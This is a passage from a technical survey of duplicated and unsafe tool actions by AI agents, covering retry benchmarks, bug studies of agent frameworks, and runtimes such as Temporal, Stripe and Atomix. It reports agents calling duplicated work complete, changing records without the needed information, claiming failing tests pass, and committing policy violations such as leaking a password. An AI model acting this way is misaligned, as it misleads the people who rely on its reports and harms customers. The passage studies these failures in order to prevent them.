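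Success rates alone can hide many duplicated actions. In Mansoor and colleagues' invoice task, the agent without the wrapper met the task's requirements in 96% to 100% of runs, depending on the fault level, but it also duplicated an action in 32% to 76% of them.

The problem can also affect established tests. Trofimov and Novikov cite a study called Rubicon, which found that the scorer of τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark, accepts a duplicated refund.

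*Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* found a related problem in τ²-bench's airline tasks by making necessary lookups fail. Some agents then changed records without the information they needed, yet still completed the task. Policies that made agents stop, hand over to someone else or check again reduced these changes, but agents also did less on their own.

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes software that warns an agent when a result breaks an expected rule, for instance when a price is negative. The software raised completion on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. This is a real gain against silent errors, which a timeout-based test like RetryBench would miss. But the completion score doesn't measure whether the agents repeated any actions on the way, so a higher score doesn't show that they acted more safely.

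### One decision and a whole task

The experiments differ most in who or what decides on a retry, and in what may have happened to the original request.

| Experiment | What decides on a retry | What may have happened to the original request |
|---|---|---|
| Sun's paired tasks | The model | It failed or succeeded |
| RetryBench | The model, once | It failed, succeeded or is still running |
| LIMBO | The model, as often as it likes within 40 calls | It failed, succeeded, ran partly or twice, or will arrive late |
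| Mansoor and colleagues' test | A model with orders to retry, or a wrapper | It failed, succeeded or ran partly |
| UndoBench | A fixed rule | It failed before, during or after the change |
| IdempotencyBench | A script | It depends on the retry system |

Despite these differences, two results were consistent across the experiments. Stable keys helped wherever the simulated service honoured them and the caller reused them, which is expected because the researchers built the services to work that way. Checking before a retry also helped when the first attempt had finished and its effect was visible. The results differ mainly in how careful the models appear, and much of that difference comes from the experiments' design.

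GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example. It left all 128 decisions unresolved in one of RetryBench's supporting tests, never risking a duplicate, but in LIMBO it duplicated the action in 65% of late commits.

The gap may arise partly because a long task gives the model more chances to retry. But this can't explain the whole gap if the model remains equally cautious. If Sol's true chance of retrying in RetryBench had been 2.3% per decision, it would have gone all 128 decisions without retrying only about one time in 20. Even at that rate, ten similar decisions in a row would lead to a retry in about 21% of tasks, far below 65%.

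The situation must have changed what Sol did. In RetryBench, a label marked the model's evidence as weak, and the model could answer "unresolved" without disrupting any later step. In LIMBO, the model did its own search for the missing action, often in a list that was up to date according to its tool description. An empty list probably looked like good evidence that the action had failed. The model also had the rest of a task to finish, and leaving one post or email unresolved meant reporting the whole task as incomplete.

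Liu and colleagues note that the tasks, contracts and settings all differed, so nobody can yet say which mattered most. A longer version of RetryBench could help by letting a model that chose to wait check again, find nothing again, and decide whether to keep waiting with the rest of its task unfinished.

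## Failures recorded in deployed systems

In the experiments, researchers decided which calls would fail. Bug reports describe failures in software that people use, but only those that somebody noticed and wrote down. Source code shows what could go wrong, but not how often it does.

### Applications built around a model

In *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined the May 2024 versions of 100 open-source applications that each combined a language model with a database of text for it to consult. They identified the real defects among more than 3,000 issue reports, then looked for similar ones in all 100 applications. They found 546 defects, which they sorted into 18 patterns.

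None of the 18 patterns is a duplicated action. This is weak evidence that duplicates were rare, because most of these applications took few actions that could be duplicated. The largest group answered questions about documents, and only 19 of the 100 made system calls.

Some of the patterns resemble the errors that critics of RPC predicted. An application called langchain-chatbot depended on the model working faster than the code that processed its output. When Shao and colleagues timed it, GPT-4 took 0.82 seconds per file and the processing code took 0.66, so the processing code tried to read from an empty queue and the application crashed. They found speed mismatches in 10 of the 13 applications with time-sensitive steps.

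Lost connections were another common problem. Of 13 applications that ran their own servers, 11 could lose a connection if requests came too far apart. AutoGPT, an early agent, kept a session open to a remote model but crashed if the user paused for longer than the 30-second limit. A local procedure stays available while its caller is idle, so this looks like a mistake carried over from local programming. But Shao and colleagues studied code and bug reports rather than the developers' beliefs, so the developers may have known that the model was remote and still overlooked the time limit.

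In other cases, the software had the necessary information but did not pass it on. DB-GPT uses a model to write database queries. In a test, 24% of the 1,534 queries it wrote contained syntax errors. The database returned an error code, but DB-GPT showed the user only a generic application error message. Applying simple rules, or retrying with the error message included, could have fixed about 27% of the faulty queries.

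The closest example to a duplicated action is Godmode-GPT, which began to repeat failed system commands after three or four rounds of conversation. Shao and colleagues attributed this to poor management of the conversation history, a problem they found in 44 of the 100 applications. The model had received the failures and then lost track of them. No reply had been lost on a network, so marking the commands as local or remote would not have helped.

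### Frameworks and tool servers

Studies of the software underneath these applications cover more bugs but omit some of the most relevant ones. Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, classified 409 fixed bugs in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents. The largest share, about 25%, were in the code that connects a framework to its models, but developers added tests to only 47% of the fixes there. The symptoms included steps that ran in an unexpected order, settings that had no effect, and incomplete records of what an agent had done. A tool that ran twice would probably be classified as steps running in an unexpected order, and an incomplete record would make the error harder to find.

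Zhang and colleagues excluded bugs caused by developers misusing a framework, and bad decisions by models when the framework worked as intended. Their study would not count a double charge that occurred because a developer added automatic retries to a "charge_customer" tool, or a duplicate announcement that a model posted after a timeout. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of framework code, but they remove most of the errors relevant to the comparison with RPC.

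In *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) analysed 833 discussions of confirmed faults in tool servers. They also surveyed 55 developers, who had encountered an average of 20 of the study's 27 kinds of fault. Only about 5% of invited developers took part, and those who had encountered many faults may have been more likely to reply.

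Many faults in tool servers are fairly mundane. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), which included a survey of 41 practitioners, found that faults in settings and configuration were the most common. Other faults show that local and remote tools fail differently even though MCP gives them the same form. A CircleCI server printed ordinary command output into the channel that carried its messages, which made it harder for the client to read them. This can happen only over stdio, MCP's local transport. An AWS server, which clients reached over HTTP, had no protection against too many requests. Moving a tool from one transport to the other may therefore remove one problem and add another.

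Owotogbe and colleagues also include cases where a server reports success even though the underlying tool has failed. This is worse than a timeout in one respect, because the reply gives the model no reason to check. Requiring an explicit error in the interface wouldn't solve the problem, because MCP already has an error flag and these servers don't set it correctly.

### How coding agents retry

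For *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven harnesses for coding agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Most of the code dates from July 2026, but for Claude Code they used a copy that had circulated publicly since March. They didn't measure how the harnesses behaved in use.

Many of these retries repeat a request to the model rather than a tool call. Gemini CLI makes up to four attempts when the model's reply breaks off. Pi, a small open-source harness, retries errors that match one of about 40 patterns. Hermes, from Nous Research, sorts failures into about 23 categories and then shortens the conversation, changes credentials, switches to another model or gives up. Like the repeated model requests in Pydantic's library, these retries mostly add delay and expense.

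If the model's message reaches its length limit, Pi refuses to run any of the tool calls in it. Software can often repair the cut-off arguments so that they look valid, but some of the contents may be missing. For example, a list of 40 customers to charge might end after 25 and still be a valid list. Because Pi runs none of the calls, the failure is clear and the model can safely write them again.

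Several harnesses also look for repeated calls.

| Harness | What counts as repetition | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | Three identical tool calls in a row | Asks the user whether to continue |
| Gemini CLI | Five identical tool calls | Stops the agent |
| Hermes | Two identical failed calls | Warns the model, and can stop it after eight |
| Claude Code, Codex and Pi | No automatic check | Nothing |

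The stop after eight calls in Hermes is off by default. These checks are meant to catch an agent stuck in a loop, and they would do little to prevent a double charge. OpenCode would let the second charge through and ask about the third. A limit of two would catch the second charge, but it would also interrupt an agent sensibly rerunning the same tests after a change. All of these checks look for exact matches, so they would miss a repeated email that the model had reworded.

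When a command exceeds its time limit, mini-SWE-agent, a research harness of about 100 lines, kills the whole group of processes that the command started. Local work in that group can't then finish late, which is the advantage that Waldo and colleagues saw in having one operating system manage both sides of a call. But if the command has already sent a charge to a payment company, killing it doesn't cancel the charge.

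Adding information to an interface helps only if someone makes sure it is true, and one of the harnesses includes an explicit contract that is false. According to OpenCode's description of its editing tool, the tool will return an error if the model tries to edit a file it hasn't read, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that checks this. The consequences are probably minor for editing, but a false statement that a payment tool ignores repeated charges could encourage a model to retry a charge.

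Some indirect evidence suggests that developers have seen agents treat failures as successes. Hermes prevents an agent from finishing if the agent has changed code without producing new evidence that the code works. Claude Code's instructions, at least in builds for Anthropic's own staff, tell the model never to say that all tests pass when the output shows failures. Developers presumably added these measures in response to this problem, but the code doesn't show how often it occurred.

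### Retry bugs in conventional software

Programmers made many mistakes with retries before AI agents existed. *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?* (Stoica, Sethi and colleagues, 2024) studied 70 retry bugs reported from 2018 to 2023 in eight widely used systems for storing, searching and processing data, such as Hadoop and Spark.

| What the code got wrong | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
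| Whether to retry | 25 | Hive resubmitted a cancelled task |
| When to retry, or how many times | 23 | HDFS retried forever if its limit was a negative number |
| How to retry | 22 | HBase left files from a failed attempt in place, and they blocked the next attempt |

Developers had labelled 80% of the bugs as major or worse. Only 0.1% to 0.5% of the systems' tests concerned retries, because the temporary errors that trigger retries almost never happen during testing. Stoica and colleagues built a tool that triggers such errors on purpose and also uses GPT-4 to look for suspicious retry code. It found 109 real bugs in a similar group of systems, along with 82 false alarms.

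Some of the 70 bugs came from interfaces that hid useful information. One part of Hadoop correctly did not retry when a user lacked permission, since trying again wouldn't help. Elsewhere, Hadoop wrapped the permission error inside a more general one, so the code retried anyway. The fix made the code check the general error for its original cause. An interface that kept the two kinds of error separate would have prevented this bug.

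The HDFS bug, however, arose because the developers hadn't considered a negative limit, not because information was hidden from them. The developers of all these systems were building distributed software and could hardly have forgotten the network. This is a problem for the stronger form of the old argument about RPC, because it shows that programmers make serious retry mistakes even when they know their calls are remote. They might make more when the network is hidden, but we can't tell from these bugs.

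### Four cases

#### A stage of work that carried on

Spark divides a large job into stages. If a stage doesn't respond in time, the job manager may start it again. In a bug that Stoica and colleagues describe, the original attempt was still working and kept updating the manager's record of running tasks. The new attempt updated the same record under the same identifier. The two sets of updates corrupted the record, and jobs got stuck.

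Of the real failures in these studies, this one most resembles a late commit. The job manager had a record of starting a second attempt, but both attempts shared an identifier, so it could not determine which one each update came from. A separate number for each attempt would have let the manager ignore updates from the old one, but marking the stage as remote would not have helped.

That is consistent with the advice to reuse an idempotency key, because Spark's manager had to tell attempts apart as well as recognise a repeat. A system that has to do both needs one identifier for the action and another for each attempt.

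#### A local model that needed the internet

Chatchat, an application for asking questions about documents, can use a model on the user's own machine. Shao and colleagues found that it wrongly requested an internet connection even when using a local model. Without a connection, the call failed, and Chatchat had no code to handle the error.

The application's developers were probably unaware of the connection, and they would have been unlikely to discover it in testing because a developer's computer is normally online. This is the closest of the four cases to the error that critics of RPC had in mind, because a call that should have been local depended on the network. A rule like Java RMI's, which makes programmers deal with network errors, might have exposed the problem before release, but the developers could also have satisfied it with an empty handler. The failure was visible and did not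 involve a repeated action.

#### A crawl that vanished from the screen

Archon lets users build a collection of reference material by crawling websites. Owotogbe and colleagues summarise a report of a crawl that kept running on the server after its progress had disappeared from the user's screen.

A user could reasonably have started a second crawl, assuming the first had died. The summary doesn't record whether anyone did. A separate way to check the crawl's status, like the one in MCP's tasks, would probably have prevented the confusion, but a bug could break that too, as one had broken Archon's progress display.

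#### An empty result for notes that existed

Basic Memory stores notes for AI systems as text files. Its "build_context" function collects related notes and accepts an address that contains the type of relation. Owotogbe and colleagues report that the function worked with "part-of" but returned nothing for "part_of", even when matching notes existed. The server accepted one format and used another internally.

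Here the caller received a normal reply with no results, although the lookup had failed. A model could easily conclude that nobody had written the notes and write them again. In LIMBO, agents made a similar mistake when they trusted an empty list. The network did not cause this failure, so labelling the call as local or remote would not have prevented it. Treating both spellings as the same address would have, and an error for an unrecognised address would at least have warned the caller.

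### What the records cannot establish

None of these four cases involves a duplicated charge or email, and only the Chatchat case clearly involves a network dependency that the developers seem to have missed. But the cases were chosen to illustrate different problems, so they can't show which is most common.

The larger studies can't show how often these errors occur per call either. They count bugs without counting the calls that worked, and one bug might affect a single call a year or thousands a day. Their samples are also biased. Owotogbe and colleagues chose the 200 projects with the most fault reports to get a wide range of faults, not to estimate how common faults were. Stoica and colleagues searched for words such as "retry" and "resubmit", so they would have missed a report that mentioned only a duplicate.

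Duplicates are probably under-reported as well. A crash is hard to miss, but when an agent reports duplicated work as completed, as LIMBO's agents usually did, nobody has a reason to file a bug. A customer may notice a second charge weeks later and get a refund from the shop, and nobody connects it to the agent. Payment companies are much better placed to estimate the rate because they have records of successful requests, refunds and disputed charges.

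It is even harder to know what would have happened with a different interface. Chatchat's developers might have handled the error if the call had been marked as remote, or they might have ignored the warning. Comparing projects with different interfaces wouldn't settle this, because their developers and tasks also differ. A company could make a better comparison within one system, for example by counting duplicate tickets per thousand calls before and after it adopted the July 2026 version of MCP, which tells clients to resend interrupted calls. But that version also removed sessions and changed how cancellation works, so even a clear rise in duplicates would be difficult to attribute to the new rule alone.

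## Runtimes that handle failures beneath the call

To reduce duplicates, a company can leave the "charge_customer" call its agents see unchanged and add software beneath it that saves progress, repeats failed steps and cleans up after abandoned tasks. If that makes the simple call safe, the critics of RPC were wrong to blame its resemblance to a local call, because the problem was weak software beneath it.

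### Replaying a program from its log

In durable execution, a runtime saves a program's progress so that the program can continue after a crash. Temporal's version splits a program into a workflow, which holds the logic, and activities, which do anything that touches the outside world. A process called a worker runs the code. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK* follows an order through a crash.

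1. The workflow asks for the distance to the customer's address. Temporal's server logs the request, a worker runs the activity, and the server logs the result.
2. The workflow starts a 30-minute timer, which the server also logs.
3. The worker crashes. After ten seconds, by default, the server hands the work out again.
4. A worker fetches the log and runs the workflow code from the beginning.
5. When the code asks for the distance, the worker finds the request in the log and supplies the saved result without running the activity.
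6. Once the code passes the last logged event, the worker issues requests for real again and sends the bill.

This works only if the workflow makes the same requests in the same order each time. In an example from Temporal, a program draws the random number 84 and starts a timer. On replay it draws 14 and skips the timer, so its requests no longer match the log and the replay cannot continue.

A model would break this rule too, since it may choose a different tool when asked again. Making each model call an activity fixes this, because the log then holds the reply. *LogAct* (2026) objects that durable workflows assume predefined control flow and predefined ways to undo actions, and that agents have neither. The second objection is harder to answer, but the first seems too strong, because a replay that reads the model's earlier replies from the log follows the same path.

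LangGraph saves checkpoints instead. According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, a program resumes from the beginning of the node, or step, where it stopped, not from the same line of code. If one node charges a customer and then emails a receipt, a crash between the two causes a second charge. LangChain therefore tells developers to wrap each such operation in a "task", whose result LangGraph saves separately.

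Developers also choose when LangGraph saves. In "sync" mode it saves before each new step, and in "async" mode it saves while the next step runs, with a small risk of missing a checkpoint. In "exit" mode it saves only when the run ends, so a run that crashes midway can't resume, and rerunning it repeats every charge.

### A crash between the charge and the log entry

Suppose the payment company takes the 50 dollars and the activity finishes, but the worker crashes before reporting the result. The log contains no result, so Temporal runs the activity again. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes this case and warns of duplicate charges. Temporal guarantees that the workflow observes one completion, but the activity may run several times.

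The runtime in *L3M* (2026) logs every effect before it happens, but a crash can still occur after the effect and before its result is recorded. Helland described the same problem for services that record which messages they have processed.

Durable steps on AWS run at least once by default, which suits reads and calls that accept an idempotency key. AWS recommends at-most-once steps for charging a card or sending a single text message, with retries disabled if the step must never run twice. Developers have to know the tool's contract to choose correctly.

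Temporal recommends a key, which the payment company has to enforce. The activity can build it from the identifiers of the workflow run and the activity, which stay the same on every retry. This avoids the trouble with keys computed from a model's wording, but it covers only Temporal's own retries. If the activity eventually fails and the model calls "charge_customer" again, the new activity has a new identifier and therefore a new key. A key based on the shop's order number would cover both Temporal's retries and the model's.

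Some research systems do close the gap. RIFL, for example, durably records each request's identity and completion inside the storage system that carries out the request. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) cites RIFL as an example of what cooperating services can achieve, and points out that a caller's own log cannot make up for a missing record at the receiver.

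### What Stripe remembers

When version 1 of Stripe's API returns a saved response to a repeated request, it marks the response as a replay in a header. If a request fails before execution, for example because of an invalid argument, Stripe saves nothing, so the caller can fix the problem and try again.

If the first request is still running, the repeated request gets a conflict error. Stripe tells the caller to wait and retry with the same key.

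Since September 2015, Stripe has checked that a repeated request has the same parameters as the original. Before then, according to its *Requests that reuse idempotency tokens but alter request parameters* (2015), it flagged a reused key only when the new request was of a different kind, so a program that mistakenly reused a key for a different charge got no warning.

Stripe's *API v2 overview* describes newer rules, though most of Stripe's interface still follows version 1.

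| What happened to the first request | Same key again, version 1 | Same key again, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeded | Stripe returns the saved response | Stripe changes nothing and returns an updated response |
| It failed after starting | Stripe returns the saved error | Stripe runs the failed work again and returns the new result |
| It is too old | After 24 hours, the repeat may charge again | After 30 days, it no longer counts as a repeat |

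The change in the second row fixes a weakness. *stripe v2*, a post on brandur.org, says version 1 left callers with a stored error and the hope that an engineer would eventually repair the charge by hand. However, version 1's main lists are always up to date, while version 2's can lag by default. A caller that uses keys is better off with version 2, but one that relies on reading the lists back may be worse off.

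A runtime and a client library that each handle retries reliably can still fail when used together. Stripe's client libraries can generate idempotency keys for their own automatic retries, but Stripe warns that an application must store its own key if it retries across separate calls or restarts. If a Temporal activity relies on the library's key and the worker crashes after the charge, the second run makes a new call with a new key, and the customer pays twice. Long pauses cause a similar problem. LangChain advertises that a program can resume a week later, by which time Stripe may have deleted a version 1 key.

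### Refunding is not undoing

Some runtimes try to protect a whole task, such as booking a trip, by reversing its earlier steps if a later one fails. They can undo a step, which restores things exactly as they were, as when a program puts back the old contents of a file that nobody else has read. Or they can compensate for a step by taking a second action to offset it.

After a refund, which is a form of compensation, the customer has still been charged 50 dollars, may have gone overdrawn in the meantime, and will find two entries on the bank statement. *Mnemosyne* (2026) likewise records a compensation as a new entry and never deletes the original. Some compensations achieve even less. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification, when people may already have read the first message.

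Compensation also depends on knowing what happened. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) counts compensating while the outcome is unknown as an error, because the runtime can't determine whether there is anything to reverse. Suppose a charge times out and the runtime checks for a payment to refund. It finds none, because the request is still in transit, and abandons the order. The charge then goes through, and the customer has paid for an abandoned order.

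The runtime also needs to know which action reverses each tool call. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that MCP's hints don't declare how to reverse a tool's effect, what that costs or how long it remains possible. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), if the runtime can't find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. This is correct for a weather lookup, but sending an email has a side effect even when no action can reverse it.

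*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies an older database technique called a saga to groups of agents. A saga pairs each step with a compensation, an action that undoes the step's effects. In the paper's example, the system books a flight to Berlin, a hotel, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If step j fails, the system runs the compensations for steps j − 1 down to 1.

This sequence assumes that the failed step did nothing. If the train company sells the ticket but the network loses its reply, the system cancels the Berlin hotel and the outward flight and leaves the customer with a train ticket. Elsewhere Chang and Geng describe reversing the failed operation itself, which would help if the system could find the booking.

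Their experiments don't test any of this. They gave four models planning puzzles from a benchmark, including a Thanksgiving dinner disrupted by a late flight and a wedding disrupted by traffic. Claude 3.7's revised dinner plan left the oven unattended. DeepSeek R1 had a driver set off for the airport at 1:00, although under the original plan he had arrived there at 12:40. These mistakes are a good reason to keep a log of completed actions outside the model's conversation, as SagaLLM does. But the experiments involved no failed tool calls or bookings that needed cancelling, and Chang and Geng report no success rates.

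### Holding an email until the task is finished

The better remedy for an email is for the runtime to hold it until the task is certain to go ahead. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) does this with transactions, which are groups of effects that should become final together. In the paper's example, an agent books a holiday.

1. The agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car. These calls run immediately because the runtime can cancel them, and the agent gets the real confirmations.
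2. The agent sends a confirmation email. Atomix holds it and replies that it is in a queue.
3. When all the calls have returned, the software coordinating the agents seals the transaction, so nobody can add to it.
4. Atomix waits until no earlier work can still affect the same bookings.
5. It releases the email and accepts the bookings as final. If the flight step fails, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

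For the fourth step, Atomix uses numbers called epochs to put transactions in order. Each resource, such as an order or a mailbox, has a frontier, which reaches epoch e only after every transaction on that resource with a lower epoch has finished. A transaction with epoch e can commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e for every resource r that it read or changed.

Suppose one agent cancels an order at epoch 5 and another changes the order's address at epoch 6. The second agent has to wait for the first. Atomix then finds that the order has changed since the second agent read it, aborts the address change and lets that agent try again with current information.

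Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on 30 retail tasks from τ-bench, using GPT-4.1. They made some calls fail before execution and others fail after taking effect but before the reply. They also introduced timeouts, duplicate deliveries and failed compensations. In a separate test, agents queued emails for tasks that the system later abandoned, so none of those emails should have gone out.

| Method | Tasks completed cleanly, 10% of calls faulty (%) | Tasks completed cleanly, 30% faulty (%) | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
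|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73 | 57 | 0 |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 63 | 53 | 200 |
| Reserve first, then confirm or cancel | 40 | 3 | 0 |
| Saga | 37 | 7 | 400 |
| No transactions | 27 | 0 | 500 |

Replaying from a checkpoint is the closest of these to durable execution, and it did about as well as Atomix on the retail tasks. There was also no clear difference in a larger run of 114 trials, with 59% for Atomix and 54% for replay. The samples are small enough to produce odd results. Without any faults, Atomix completed 60% of ten tasks, a lower rate than when 10% of calls were faulty. Mohammadi and colleagues also wrote their own versions of the alternatives for the comparison, so the saga's 7% does not measure the performance of any commercial product.

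Atomix stood out more in the email test, where a replay could send a message again and a saga could not recall a sent one. Atomix sent no emails wrongly, but this mostly confirms that holding an email prevents it from being sent. When the developers mislabelled the email tool, Atomix released 300 of the 500 emails.

Atomix had mixed results with duplicate deliveries. In one simulated test where duplicates affected 30% of calls, every Atomix run ended cleanly, compared with 12% of runs without transactions. In another, which involved several agents and emails, duplicates affected 10% of calls, and 85% of runs ended cleanly with Atomix, compared with 86% without transactions.

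Delaying creates its own problems. An agent that needs a hotel's answer before booking can't wait until the end of the task to email the question. And if a task ends with two emails, the first may go out and the second fail. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that no runtime above the tools can prevent this.

In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) criticise agent software for presenting tools as "isolated RPCs". They worry more that this hides the connections between calls than that it hides the network. An agent might read a log that contains a password, summarise the log and post the summary to a company chat. Each call looks reasonable alone, but together they leak the password.

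Cordon makes file changes in a separate copy and holds messages in an outbox until it has checked the task as a whole. Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that each included an attempt to break a policy. An ordinary agent committed the violation in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 of the violations, and Cordon stopped all of them. In all 15 trials where an agent damaged its files, Cordon restored them well enough for work to continue. The best method based on Git, a common tool for tracking file versions, did so in 12. With every risky action approved, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6.

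None of these trials involved a lost reply, so they don't show whether Cordon prevents duplicates. However, it is designed not to resend a message after a crash unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

### Two agents and one faulty image

Waldo and colleagues listed concurrency as a difference between local and remote calls that an interface could not hide. Agents make concurrency problems worse because they take seconds or minutes between reading something and acting on it, and another process can change it in that time.

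*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records an example on a live cluster of servers. A bad update had left several services running a faulty software image, and one agent had to repair them. A second agent had to create a "canary", a trial copy of one service that would later take a small share of real traffic.

1. The first agent lists the affected services.
2. At 4.5 seconds, the second agent reads the service's current image, which is still the faulty one.
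3. At 6.1 seconds, it creates the canary from that image.
4. At 8.2 seconds, the first agent repairs the services on its list, which doesn't include the canary.

Both agents report success, and the canary keeps the faulty image. No call failed, and the agents never changed the same object, so neither an idempotency key nor a rule against editing each other's work would have helped. If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have ended up with the right image.

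Locks are the traditional solution. In Atomix's tests, four agents cancelled and modified the same orders. Locking each call separately left about five conflicts per run, because an agent released the lock while it was planning. A lock on the whole workflow prevented all the conflicts but made agents wait, even when they were working on different orders. Atomix also prevented all the conflicts, without making agents wait.

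Lyu and colleagues found bigger problems on ten tasks designed to make agents collide. Without coordination, only 13% of trials passed. Locks caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial and left the agents barely faster than working one at a time. Restarting an agent after each conflict was slower than working one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

CoAgent instead notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent decides whether its plan still holds. This was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, with correctness within 5% of that baseline. In 5% of trials, a fairly cheap model misjudged whether a notification mattered. CoAgent does handle some failures without showing them to the agent, by reversing and reordering changes that landed in the wrong order. But much of its advantage comes from telling the agent about changes that an ordinary tool call would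 have hidden.

### What the developer still has to declare

There is a strong case for handling failures below the call when the call is a charge. The shop can run "charge_customer" as a durable step, derive an idempotency key from the order number and send it to Stripe. If the step is retried while Stripe still holds the key, Stripe charges the customer only once. The model uses the same name and arguments and doesn't need to understand networks. Li's experiment with keys on every write also supports this approach. A uniform call is therefore not dangerous in itself.

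Like Orleans and Service Weaver, these systems spare one party the details of remote calls by requiring another to supply them. Temporal makes developers separate activities from workflow code and set at least one timeout for each activity. LangChain asks developers to mark side effects as tasks. Atomix needs about 17 lines per tool to describe what the tool touches and whether the runtime can reverse its effects. The services also had to change to support idempotency keys, which the queue in Waldo and colleagues' story lacked.

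Wrong declarations are hard for the caller to notice. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately described a tool's resources too narrowly, 66 of 200 trials ended in conflicts. A model can't correct such a mistake if it never sees the declaration, and it may trust the layer beneath it too much, as GPT-6 Sol apparently did with Li's guard.

### An email that may already have gone

Suppose the task is complete and the runtime releases a correct email, but the connection to the mail server then breaks. The server offers no key and no way to recall a message. Holding the email back can no longer help, so the runtime needs a policy.

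| Policy | If the server had accepted the email | If it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Run the step again, the default in Temporal and AWS | 2 emails | 1 email |
| Never run it again, as with AWS's at-most-once steps without retries | 1 email | No email |
| Stop and record it for review, as Cordon does | 1 email and a review | No email until someone acts |

*Agent libOS* (2026) takes a similar approach to Cordon and blocks automatic repeats until it has enough evidence of what happened. That evidence may never arrive. The runtime could search the Sent folder first, like the wrapper that Mansoor and colleagues tested, but Li's proof about late commits applies to runtimes as well as models.

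The right policy depends on the message. A customer will hardly mind getting two password-reset emails, but two notices of a 50-dollar refund may lead them to expect 100 dollars. A runtime that treats both messages alike will handle one of them badly, and the model that wrote them cannot prevent this unless the interface lets it mark the difference.
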